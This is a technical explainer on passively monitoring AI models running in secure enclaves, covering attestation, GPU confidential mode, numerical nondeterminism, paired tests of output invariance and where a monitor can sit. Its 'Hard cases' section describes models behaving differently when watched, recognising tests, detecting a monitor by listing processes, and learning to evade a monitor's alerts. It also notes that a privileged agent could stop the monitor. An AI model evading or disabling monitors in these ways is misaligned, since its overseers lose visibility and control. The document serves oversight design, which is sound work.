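# Passive real-time monitoring of an AI model inside a secure enclave

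## How a model runs inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The processor enforces this separation in hardware, so even the operating system and the machine's administrators cannot read the enclave's memory. Engineers also call an enclave a trusted execution environment, and they call working inside one confidential computing. In AI, enclaves are mainly used on rented hardware. They let a company run a model in someone else's data centre while hiding the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the users' data from the data centre's owner. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting the step that splits a prompt into pieces, lists Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies building such services for language models.

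The protection that keeps the operator out of an enclave also makes the model inside hard to monitor. A passive monitor is a program that records and reports what a model does without blocking, editing or delaying its outputs. On an ordinary server, the operator can attach one from outside by reading the model's memory or traffic. An enclave prevents this, so anyone who wants telemetry (records of the running model) must either build the recorder into the software inside the enclave or rely on what crosses the enclave's boundary.

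### The parties and their secrets

Without an enclave, the prompt, the reply and the weights are all unencrypted in memory while a model runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could read them: the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones), another customer on the same machine, or someone with physical access to it. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, so the data has to be unencrypted somewhere. An enclave limits the places where it is unencrypted.

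*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from three parties. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants the weights and architecture hidden from everyone else. The data owner sends inputs and receives outputs, and wants both hidden from the model owner and the company that runs the machines. That company, the third party, wants to assure its customers that it cannot see their weights or data. The host consists of the company's machine, operating system, hypervisor and operator outside the enclave. It cannot read the enclave's memory, but it still controls the network, scheduling and power, and can switch the model off at any time.

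An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector, would be a fourth party. Gloria Z (2026) observes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that an auditor can check an enclave in much the same way as a user's app does before it opens a session. The auditor wants evidence about how the model is behaving, but the model owner would rather not give up trade secrets to supply it, and the data owner doesn't want strangers reading prompts. The auditor may also want to keep its alarm criteria secret, since a model owner who knows exactly which outputs raise an alarm could train the model to avoid them.

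### Enclaves for one program, enclaves for a whole machine

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single process. Little software sits inside the boundary, which makes that software easier to inspect, but developers had to write programs specially for SGX. The protected memory is also small, while a language model's weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes. Once a program outgrows the protected memory, the processor has to swap encrypted pages in and out, and *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes the loss of speed as substantial.

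Newer designs put the boundary around an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. This is called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Designs for large language models generally use confidential virtual machines because they can hold terabytes of memory and run existing software unchanged.

The drawback is that much more now sits inside the boundary, including anyone who can log in. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines. A Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine with one command and then act as its most privileged user. This doesn't require any hardware protection to fail, because the software allows the access. *EnclaveX* restores a process-level check inside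 the virtual machine. The application gets its decryption keys only after its own code passes the check, and the guest operating system can no longer dump memory.

### Starting the model

When the host launches a confidential virtual machine, the processor assigns it an encryption key that lasts only for that run. An encryption engine on the processor encrypts data on its way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space, but it can read only ciphertext. Gloria Z points out that it can still observe which addresses the virtual machine accesses.

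Measurement begins as the machine boots. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. Before each stage of software hands over to the next, the system hashes the next stage and folds the result into a protected register:

$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{next component}))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on everything loaded and the order in which it was loaded. Changing the kernel or adding a program to the measured image changes the final value.

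Most large models also need a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory that the CPU's encryption does not cover. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the H100 generation. NVIDIA publishes few details, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the mechanism from intercepted traffic between the drivers and the chip. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine. The GPU first boots firmware signed by NVIDIA. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for their communication channels. A firewall blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory and most of the control registers. To test the firewall, the researchers read about 4.2 million register positions on an H100 from the host. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042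 positions still returned some value, and no public document explains what those positions do.

The GPU's memory is unencrypted, unlike the CPU's. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, explain that the design relies on access control alone to protect data in the GPU's memory, because an attacker would have to open the chip package to reach it physically. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange data through a staging buffer that the host can read, so the sender encrypts all confidential data before placing it there.

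On a system with several H100s, an older GPU, confidential mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but not traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic too, and Asad and Grunseid used this encryption on eight B200 GPUs. NVIDIA advertises the same protection across a whole rack for its newer Vera Rubin system, which VentureBeat describes as covering 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

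The virtual machine can now prove its state to an outsider through attestation. The hardware signs a statement of the enclave's measurements with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces its own report, which includes a random number chosen by the verifier so that nobody can reuse an old report. The verifier then compares the hashes in the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

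The enclave loads the model only after these steps. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights are stored encrypted in ordinary storage, and a separate key management service holds the key. The enclave sends that service its attestation, which contains a one-time public key generated inside the enclave. The service checks the signature and the measurements, encrypts the weights' key with the one-time public key and sends it back. The host relays these messages but cannot decrypt the weights' key, because the matching private key never leaves the enclave. The enclave then decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU through the staging buffer.

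The host can still start altered software, but that software will fail attestation and won't receive the key it needs to decrypt the model. This protection depends on where the key service runs. If the service belongs to the model owner's account with the same cloud company, an intruder who takes over an administrator's login can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave.

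### One request, from prompt to reply

Before sending a prompt, the user's app asks the enclave for its attestation, checks it, and encrypts the prompt so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The host forwards the ciphertext. Some services instead decrypt prompts at the cloud company's gateway and pass them on unencrypted, which exposes the user's data even though the weights may still be secret.

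Inside the virtual machine, software decrypts the prompt and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. The token numbers go to the GPU, which turns each one into a long list of numbers and passes the list through the model's layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the numbers in these intermediate lists are called activations. The GPU stores some of them in the key-value cache so that it does not have to process the whole text again for every new token.

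After the last layer the model gives a score $z_i$ to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of token is. In the sampling step, the software draws one token according to these probabilities. A copy of the token goes back to the CPU, again encrypted, and the model repeats the process with that token added to the text. The enclave encrypts the reply for the user, either piece by piece as it grows or once it is complete, and passes it to the host for delivery.

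A monitor inside the enclave could in principle record the text, tokens, activations, probabilities or random draw, and how long each step took. The host sees when encrypted messages pass and how large they are. It cannot use the usual diagnostic tools, because confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters.

A decision model returns a score or a choice instead of free text, and running it takes fewer steps. The enclave decrypts a list of features, such as an applicant's income and existing debts. The model computes a score between, say, 0 and 1, and a rule compares the score with a threshold. This process usually has no sampling step or loop. Many such models are small enough to run on the CPU alone, so a process enclave may be enough. A monitor can observe the features, the score, the threshold and the decision, plus any internal values the model computes.

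Published figures for how much this encryption slows a model vary widely. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, put the loss of throughput on Blackwell GPUs at 1–3% in a well-configured system. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two fairly small language models. Schambach and colleagues measured a gap of 62.8% on an H200 when the model handled one request at a time and 35.0% when it handled 64 at once. These figures are not contradictory, because the hardware, models and software all differ.

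Asad and Grunseid offer a plausible reason for the spread. Each command from CPU to GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, while the arithmetic on the GPU ran at nearly full speed. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per token step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the commands so the CPU could launch them together, the factor fell to 1.04. The slowdown thus depends heavily on how often the CPU and GPU communicate, and a monitor that copied extra data out of the GPU at every token would add to that communication.

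### What attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that genuine hardware, in its protected mode, loaded software with a particular hash. The hash is little use to someone who doesn't know what software it came from. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the enclave's source code. They also suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the result is identical to the published program.

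Even then, the parties know only what the program is. Gloria Z describes a user who runs an AI assistant in an Amazon enclave and confirms through attestation that it is exactly the intended software. The attestation is correct, but the developers wrote the assistant to send every prompt to an outside model over the internet, so the data still leaves the enclave.

In the reference design, the measured program is a general-purpose loader that can serve many different models, so its hash does not necessarily identify the weights loaded later. Even when the weights are known, a hash doesn't show whether the model treats loan applicants fairly or gives dangerous advice. Attestation establishes what was in the enclave at launch, but the model's behaviour depends on inputs it receives afterwards, so learning about that behaviour requires observing the model while it runs.

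### Two example deployments

The amount of activity to observe varies widely, as two invented cases show. In the first, a bank runs a loan-scoring model in an enclave on a rented cloud machine. The bank owns the model, the applicants supply the data, the cloud company is the host, and a financial regulator is the auditor. The model makes 10,000 decisions a day, or one every 8.6 seconds on average. At a kilobyte per decision, a complete record of the features and scores would take 10 megabytes a day.

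In the second, an AI developer serves a language model from rented GPUs. The model has 80 layers of width 8,192, so each layer produces a list of 8,192 numbers for each token. One token yields 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 activations, counting only the list each layer passes on. The service produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, or 86.4 million a day.

A model of this shape typically has around 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. They fit on a single B200, which has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, but not on an 80-gigabyte H100. A developer who split the model across two H100s would send activations between them over an unencrypted link.

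## What it means to monitor without changing the outputs

A passive monitor should leave a model's outputs unchanged, a property called output invariance. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a privacy system that splits a language model between a confidential virtual machine and an ordinary cloud GPU. The system must return exactly the response that the original model would give with the same sampling settings. A monitor can aim for the same standard, although some users don't need an exact match, and the standard doesn't cover speed.

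### What has to stay the same

The strictest version of output invariance requires identical bits. Let $x$ be the request and $s$ the seed, the number that fixes the model's random draws. If $f_{\text{off}}$ and $f_{\text{on}}$ give the output without and with the monitor, then for every request and seed

$$f_{\text{on}}(x, s) = f_{\text{off}}(x, s)$$

A single changed comma breaks this condition.

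A weaker version requires an identical output distribution. Every possible reply $y$ must be as likely with the monitor on as with it off:

$$P_{\text{on}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{off}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a monitor records a random 1% of requests, and takes its random numbers from the same generator the model uses to sample its replies. Each number the monitor takes shifts the model's later draws, so individual replies change, but no reply becomes more or less likely. Ordinary users are no worse off, but an investigator can no longer reproduce a harmful reply from its seed.

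The third version requires identical decisions. Only the part of the output that someone acts on must match, such as a loan approval, a call to an outside tool or the final number in a calculation. The wording around it may vary. Identical bits guarantee identical decisions, but an identical distribution does not, because two runs that draw from it can give the same applicant different answers.

It is reasonable to require bit-for-bit identical outputs from the bank's loan model, because the model uses no randomness and its calculation is short. A tiny change in the score matters only when the score is very close to the threshold, where it would reverse the applicant's result. Identical bits are much harder to achieve for a chat service, so the developer may accept an identical distribution of outputs instead.

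Timing needs its own requirement, because a monitor could delay every reply by ten seconds and still pass all three tests. The limit on delay should cover the slowest replies as well as the median. A monitor that is usually fast may occasionally stall, for example when a buffer fills up, and an app that times out after a few seconds then gets no reply.

### Filters, shadow models and audits

Several other tools also watch a model's behaviour, and people sometimes call them monitoring too.

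A passive monitor may run the same classifier on the same text as an output filter, but the reply goes out whatever the classifier returns. An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it and can block or edit it. Even a filter that never blocks anything adds delay, because it holds the text until the check finishes.

In a shadow deployment, a second model receives copies of the live requests and the operator discards its answers. A bank might run a new loan model this way for a month before relying on it. This shows what the new model would have decided, whereas a passive monitor records the model whose decisions take effect. A shadow model can interfere with the live one if they share a GPU, since they compete for its memory and processing time.

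A periodic audit tests the model at intervals, usually with prompts or cases the auditor chose. The auditor can probe rare situations that live traffic might not produce for months, but learns nothing about what happened between audits. The model may also respond differently to a test than to a real request.

### How reading can change a result

Copying a number from memory does not alter it, but what the software has to do to make the copy possible can affect the model's outputs.

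Inference software often combines several steps of the calculation into one GPU routine, called a kernel, so the values between those steps may never reach the GPU's main memory. A monitor that needs those values can force the software to run the steps separately, using different kernels. Recording also takes up memory. In the 80-layer example, the activations are 1.3 megabytes per token at two bytes per value, so ten seconds of recordings at 1,000 tokens a second would fill 13 gigabytes. The weights leave only about 43 gigabytes free on a B200, and the key-value cache needs that space, so the server might have to process fewer requests at a time.

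Both changes can affect the output because computers round numbers as they add them. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates the effect with the number 1e20, which is 1 followed by 20 zeros:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the top line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 falls beyond the last digit the computer can store. Subtracting the large number then gives zero. In the bottom line, the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The order of the additions changes the result, although it would not in exact arithmetic. In another demonstration, the company added eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

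A language model adds up thousands of products at each step. To do this quickly, a GPU routine splits a long sum into pieces, adds up each piece separately and combines the results. The best split depends on how much other work there is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, so a routine may split the same sum differently when the batch is larger. The answer to one user's prompt can then depend on how many other people are using the service.

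Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel parts finish. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong for language models. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit, but they changed when the batch size did. Batch size does not explain every case, however. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single prompt repeatedly on an H100 with nothing else in the batch, and still got different texts with the default routine for attention (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones). The texts became identical once they switched that routine off.

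In one of those runs, the score for a token at step 280 dropped from 24.625 to 24.5. This is the smallest possible change for a number of that size in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. The drop put another token in first place, and the model chose that one because it was using greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the two texts diverged from there.

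Random sampling reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. At a temperature of 1, lowering the logit of one of two equally likely tokens by 0.125 changes their probabilities from 50–50 to about 53–47. With the same seed, the model picks a different token only if the random draw falls in the small gap between the old and new probabilities.

Thinking Machines Lab also measured how often replies diverge. It asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

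These differences are often harmless, but some change the model's final answer or the function it calls. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With standard software, the text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, while the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Qi and colleagues found that 2 of 188 requests for a function call produced a different call when the batch changed. Reasoning models may be more affected, since they write a long intermediate text before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in that text can lead to different chains of thought, which affects accuracy.

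These experiments show that a change of routine or batch can alter a reply. A monitor could plausibly cause either change, but none of the experiments switched a monitor on and off, and how often real monitors cause such changes remains unmeasured.

### Removing the background noise

If replies already vary with the load, it is hard to tell whether a monitor has changed them. Batch-invariant routines prevent this variation by adding up each request's numbers in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab used such routines, all 1,000 of its replies to a prompt about Richard Feynman were identical.

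Batch-invariant software runs more slowly than standard software. In the company's test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved attention routine. In later tests, Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs deterministic treatment can force its whole batch onto the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%.

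Researchers have since found faster methods. Xin and colleagues kept the fast routines but stopped the software from choosing between them according to the batch. This cut the time per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard. Others keep the shape of the batch fixed and fill empty places with padding. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15–324% higher throughput with this approach than with batch-invariant inference. But the guarantee holds only for one fixed arrangement. In Qi and colleagues' scheme, for instance, a different batch size may still give a different reply.

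A monitor can also change the outputs of a model that uses batch-invariant routines if it changes which routine runs. Two routines can each be unaffected by the batch and still round the same sum differently. Xin and colleagues compared two settings of one attention routine, and 31 of 32 recorded log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) differed between them. Yet 18 settings of another routine gave identical results, down to the last bit. They couldn't tell from the source code which settings would agree, so they had to run them and compare the results.

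The developer can avoid this problem by keeping the recording routines in place all the time and using the switch only to control whether the software saves the values. The calculation is then the same whether or not the values are saved. However, the software with these routines becomes the new baseline, and its outputs may differ slightly from those of the original software, which has no recording routines.

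### A test with paired runs

The direct way to test whether a monitor changes the outputs is to run the same request with it on and off. Everything else should stay fixed, including the weights, the software version, the type and number of GPUs and the sampling settings. The test should run inside an enclave in confidential mode, because the monitor will run there. If the monitor's setting is part of what the enclave measures at launch, the two configurations will have different hashes, and the test report should list both.

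Each request needs its own seed, and batch-invariant routines should be on. In vLLM, a single setting turns them on, and the user supplies the seed with the request. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta and lists the models on which the developers have checked it. Random sampling needs particular care because Xin and colleagues found that, in SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded replies changed in all 20 test cases where one other request in the batch used a different sampling method.

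The tester should therefore run every request at least three times, twice with the monitor off and once with it on. If the two "off" runs differ, the software is not yet deterministic and the test cannot isolate the monitor's effect. The load should vary between runs, as it will in real use. For each pair of runs, the tester compares the tokens, the final decision and the time taken. Comparing the bits of the log-probabilities, as Xin and colleagues did, also helps because it can reveal a change too small to alter a token in that run.

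The length of the replies matters too. A test that stopped after 100 tokens would have missed every difference in the Feynman experiment.

Huang and colleagues ran a paired test of this kind on their split system, with a fixed seed and a deterministic sampler. Every token matched on all four datasets. They had also argued from algebra that the outputs must be identical, because the system adds a random mask to the data before sending it to the GPU and later subtracts the mask's effect. That argument holds in exact arithmetic, but in floating point, adding a large number and then subtracting it can lose small values, as happened to the 0.1 above. The paired runs are therefore the better evidence, but the paper doesn't report the number of pairs, which determines how rare a difference the test could have missed.

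Suppose a tester compares $n$ pairs and finds no difference. Let $p$ be the true probability that a randomly chosen request would give a different output. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no difference at all is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

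$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the tester finds no difference in 10,000 pairs, the true rate of differences is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If the tester finds one difference, the bound rises to about 4.7 in 10,000.

Even after a clean test of this size, up to three of the bank's 10,000 daily decisions could change. The language model in the other example produces 86.4 million tokens a day. If a typical reply has 500 tokens, that is 172,800 replies, of which up to about 52 could change. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million clean pairs. A bank could run these fairly quickly on a small loan model, but running them on a large language model would be expensive.

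The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Ten thousand copies of one prompt provide little more evidence than a single copy. If the sample contains no very long documents, the bound does not cover them.

Without deterministic software, the test is much weaker. Suppose 2.5% of decisions change between two runs even with the monitor off, which is close to the higher of the two rates that Xin and colleagues found. About 250 of 10,000 off/off pairs would then differ. A tester would compare that count with the count from 10,000 on/off pairs, but the two could easily differ by about 43 by chance. The monitor could therefore change 40 decisions in 10,000 without being detected, compared with 3 if the software were deterministic.

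Paired runs, one with the monitor off and one with it on, can test whether the output bits or the model's decisions stay the same. Testing whether the probability distribution stays the same takes another method, because one reply shows little about how likely the others were. The tester can feed the same fixed text through the model with the monitor off and then on, and compare all the token probabilities at each step. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ in the first and second runs, the gap between the distributions is half the sum of $|p_i - q_i|$ over all tokens. For example, if a choice between two tokens moves from 50–50 to 53–47, the gap is 0.03.

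### Hard cases

A monitor that delays replies is not fully passive, even if the text stays identical. For example, copying data out of the GPU at every token might make each reply take 5% longer. Some delay is unavoidable in practice, so the parties have to agree on how much they will accept. Delay can also change the text indirectly. When replies take longer, more requests overlap, which changes the batches and, on standard software, the rounding. Timing and output are separate requirements, but only batch-invariant software keeps delay from changing the output.

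Language models sometimes behave differently when they are being watched. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2. The variety of words grew by 24–25% between the first round and the last when the prompt stated that researchers were monitoring the debate, and by 17.7% when it described an audience that was not monitoring. This is a small preprint about one model and one debate topic, and it measured wording rather than decisions. More importantly, the models could react because the prompt mentioned the monitoring.

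A silent monitor adds nothing to the prompt, but the model could still detect it through a side channel. An AI agent that can run commands inside the enclave could list the active programs and find the monitor among them, and that list would become part of its input. If the outputs are bit-for-bit identical with the monitor on and off, the model cannot have reacted to the monitor in those runs. However, a paired test that replays recorded tool results would miss this side channel, so the tester should also run some pairs with live tools.

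Most research on this question is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. These figures don't measure whether a model can detect a monitor in an enclave.

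Recognising a test is also different from acting on it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) strengthened or suppressed test awareness inside several models and found that their behaviour shifted, but by an amount and in a direction that depended on the model and the task. Models also don't always mention that they suspect a test. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in its tests for scheming. Li and colleagues treat such counts as a lower bound on how often models are aware of being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in ordinary traffic, also warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

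Passive monitoring has an advantage over periodic audits because it records real requests and so does not depend on the model mistaking a test for one. But a model may have learned in training that its developers usually record its conversations. It would then behave as if observed whether the monitor is on or off, and a test comparing its outputs in the two conditions would find no difference.

Suppose the bank's monitor reports a sudden fall in approvals, and the staff respond by changing the threshold. Later applicants get different decisions because of the monitor, although it never changed a reply. Alerts are there for staff to act on, so it makes sense to define output invariance for a fixed version of the model and its settings. The staff's change creates a new version, which they should log and test again. But if a script stops the model as soon as an alert arrives, without a person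 deciding, the monitor and script together work as an output filter.

A monitor that doesn't change a model's outputs can still influence later versions if the developer trains them on the records it collected. Each version can pass the paired test despite this influence. The effect is most worrying if the developer trains the model to produce fewer alerts, because the model may learn to avoid the patterns the monitor detects while keeping the behaviour behind them. The parties can forbid training on these records, or at least require the developer to disclose it, so that an auditor comparing alert rates across versions knows which versions were trained on them.

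## Where the monitor can sit and what it records there

Where a monitor sits partly determines how much it risks changing the model's outputs. A monitor on the host leaves the model's software untouched, but it can record little more than the size and timing of encrypted messages. Building the monitor into the inference software lets it record every number the model computes, but it then uses memory and processing time that the model also needs. A monitor can also run as a separate process inside the enclave, in a gateway that handles prompts and replies, or in a second enclave.

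### Why ordinary tools fail

On an ordinary server, engineers diagnose a program with a debugger, which pauses it and reads its memory, or a tracer, which logs the steps it takes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list breakpoints, traces and counters among the features that an enclave turns off, because anyone who could use them could read the secrets inside. In a confidential virtual machine, this restriction applies to tools on the host, but the operating system inside can still debug its own programs.

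The GPU is more restrictive. Its performance counters are circuits that count events on the chip, and engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that confidential mode turns the counters off because their values could reveal what the GPU is doing. Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging port. Most servers also have a small management computer that lets technicians inspect the machine remotely, but in confidential mode it can obtain only basic health information about the GPU.

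Timing a calculation is harder in confidential mode, where NVIDIA's release notes for August 2025 list the standard functions for timing GPU work as unsupported (NVIDIA, 2025). FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, instead reads a clock register on the GPU to time several versions of a routine and keep the fastest. A monitor that slowed the GPU during this trial could lead FlashInfer to keep a different version, which might round results differently. The developer should therefore fix the choice of routines before running a paired test.

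NVIDIA's developer mode, CC-DevTools, turns the counters back on. NVIDIA's announcement of confidential computing on the H100 says the security protections are disabled in this mode, whereas Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the encryption stays on. Either way, the mode is unsuitable for real prompts. The attestation report shows when a GPU is in developer mode, and verification then fails.

The release notes also list as a known issue that the GPU is already marked as ready in developer mode. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks all work until the user or the attestation software marks the GPU as ready. A user in developer mode who skips the attestation check could therefore send private data to a GPU whose counters are on. Developer mode is still useful in a laboratory, where engineers can run made-up prompts to find out which part of a monitor slows the model down.

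Intel TDX has comparable settings, called attributes, which the host chooses when it creates the virtual machine. The debug attribute gives up the main protection by letting the host read and change the virtual machine's private memory (Intel, 2025). The performance-monitoring attribute is much less drastic, since it lets software inside the virtual machine use the processor's counters. The documentation for QEMU, a program that hosts use to launch virtual machines, lists this attribute among the features the host can configure. If the host has allowed it, an inside monitor can count events on the CPU even though the GPU's counters stay off.

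Two further attributes let the host turn on processor profiling while the virtual machine runs, and Intel warns that both could leak information. A verifier has to check the attributes as well as the software's hash, because a debuggable virtual machine can load the same software as a protected one. IETF's draft standard *TDX EAT profile* (2024) makes this check simple by giving the debug and performance-monitoring attributes their own true-or-false entries in the attestation result.

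Nobody can attach a full monitor from outside, so it has to be part of the software that the enclave measures at launch. A monitor installed later would not change the launch measurement, so a remote party couldn't tell whether it was there. An enclave that accepted new programs after launch could also accept one that steals prompts. The measurement should also cover the monitor's settings. If the host supplies an unmeasured file that sets how many requests to record, the host can set the number to zero without changing the measurement.

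Updates are slower because every new version of the monitor changes the hash. The key service must approve the new hash before it releases the weights, and the users' apps must accept it too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want data owners to be able to confirm that the enclave doesn't log their data in a way that allows later access. A monitor is a kind of logger, so data owners need to inspect its source code and the rule for which records may leave the enclave.

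### What each position offers

The table compares the five positions. All except the host also depend on the hardware manufacturers, whose keys sign the attestation, and none can send records anywhere without the host's network.

| Position | What it records | What it misses | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the host | Size and timing of encrypted messages, power use | Text, scores and internal values | The host |
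| Separate process in the enclave | Files, network connections, other programs, and anything the inference software passes on | Internal values on the GPU | The enclave's developer and anyone who can log in |
| Gateway | Prompts, replies and response times | Internal values and any work that bypasses the gateway | The gateway's operator |
| Inside the inference software | Text, token probabilities, activations, random draws | Actions by other programs | The developer of that software |
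| Second enclave | Copies that the first enclave sends | Anything the first enclave doesn't send | The developers of both enclaves' software |

### Outside, on the host

The host can count the bank's encrypted requests and measure how long each answer takes. If the usual 10,000 requests a day became 20,000, the host would notice without decrypting anything. The host can also measure the server's electricity use at the socket. A GPU that draws full power at night, when no requests are arriving, may be doing unreported work.

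Some processor data is also available. On processors that support the feature, two of Intel's counters keep counting non-idle cycles while an ordinary TDX virtual machine is active. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves some information about the command queue unencrypted.

These records don't depend on the software inside the enclave, which helps an auditor because a dishonest model owner can't simply edit them. But the host could falsify them, and they don't show whether the bank's model approved or declined anyone.

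A host can sometimes learn much more than this. In *CounterSEVeillance* (2025), Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues found that the hypervisor could still read 228 types of performance-counter event from AMD's confidential virtual machines. They used such readings to recover secret keys that the virtual machine was supposed to protect. Cloud companies could turn the counters off, but TU Graz, where most of the researchers work, notes that the companies rely on them to monitor their own systems. *TEEcorrelate*, a later proposal from Weissteiner's research, would limit the leak and let hosts keep using the counters. It would increase running time by an estimated 0.09% or so.

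Network traffic can also leak information. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (November 2025) found that someone who watches the encrypted traffic between a user and a language model can often infer the topic of the conversation without breaking the encryption or accessing the server.

Such leaks would be a poor basis for monitoring, although using them requires no change to the enclave. Manufacturers and AI companies try to close leaks once they know about them, so the monitor could stop working after any update. While a leak remained open, anyone else in the same position as the monitor could use it to spy on users. The findings also mean that an auditor should treat a detailed log of message sizes and times as sensitive, even though it contains no text.

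### Inside the enclave

A separate process inside the enclave can record what happens around the model, which matters most when the model is an AI agent that can run commands. The process could log which files the agent opened, which programs it started and which addresses it tried to contact. The model can keep running if the monitor crashes, and the auditor's own engineers could write the monitor without changing the inference software.

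A monitor that runs as a separate program has limited access to the GPU. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the mode that joins eight GPUs of the H100's generation doesn't support the usual way for programs to share GPU memory. The monitor therefore can't read activations that way and depends on the inference software to copy them out. The notes also list as unsupported the service that lets several programs use one GPU at the same time. If the monitor runs its own classifier on the model's GPU, the classifier and the model will have to take turns, which could delay replies.

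The separation is also only as strong as the operating system inside the virtual machine. An administrator or agent with full privileges there can stop the monitor or change what it reads, which is a good reason to run the agent under a restricted account.

A gateway sits between the users and the model. It decrypts each prompt, passes it on, and handles the reply on its way back. One gateway can cover several models. It doesn't alter the inference software, so it is unlikely to change the rounding in the model's calculations. But every reply passes through it, so to remain passive it must forward the text at once, analyse a copy, and keep forwarding if the analysis fails.

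A gateway on the cloud company's ordinary servers exposes the prompts to the company. Running the gateway inside the model's enclave, or in an enclave of its own, avoids this. Wherever it runs, the gateway records only what passes through it, so it misses reasoning text that the service removes before replying and commands that an agent runs without sending a message through the gateway.

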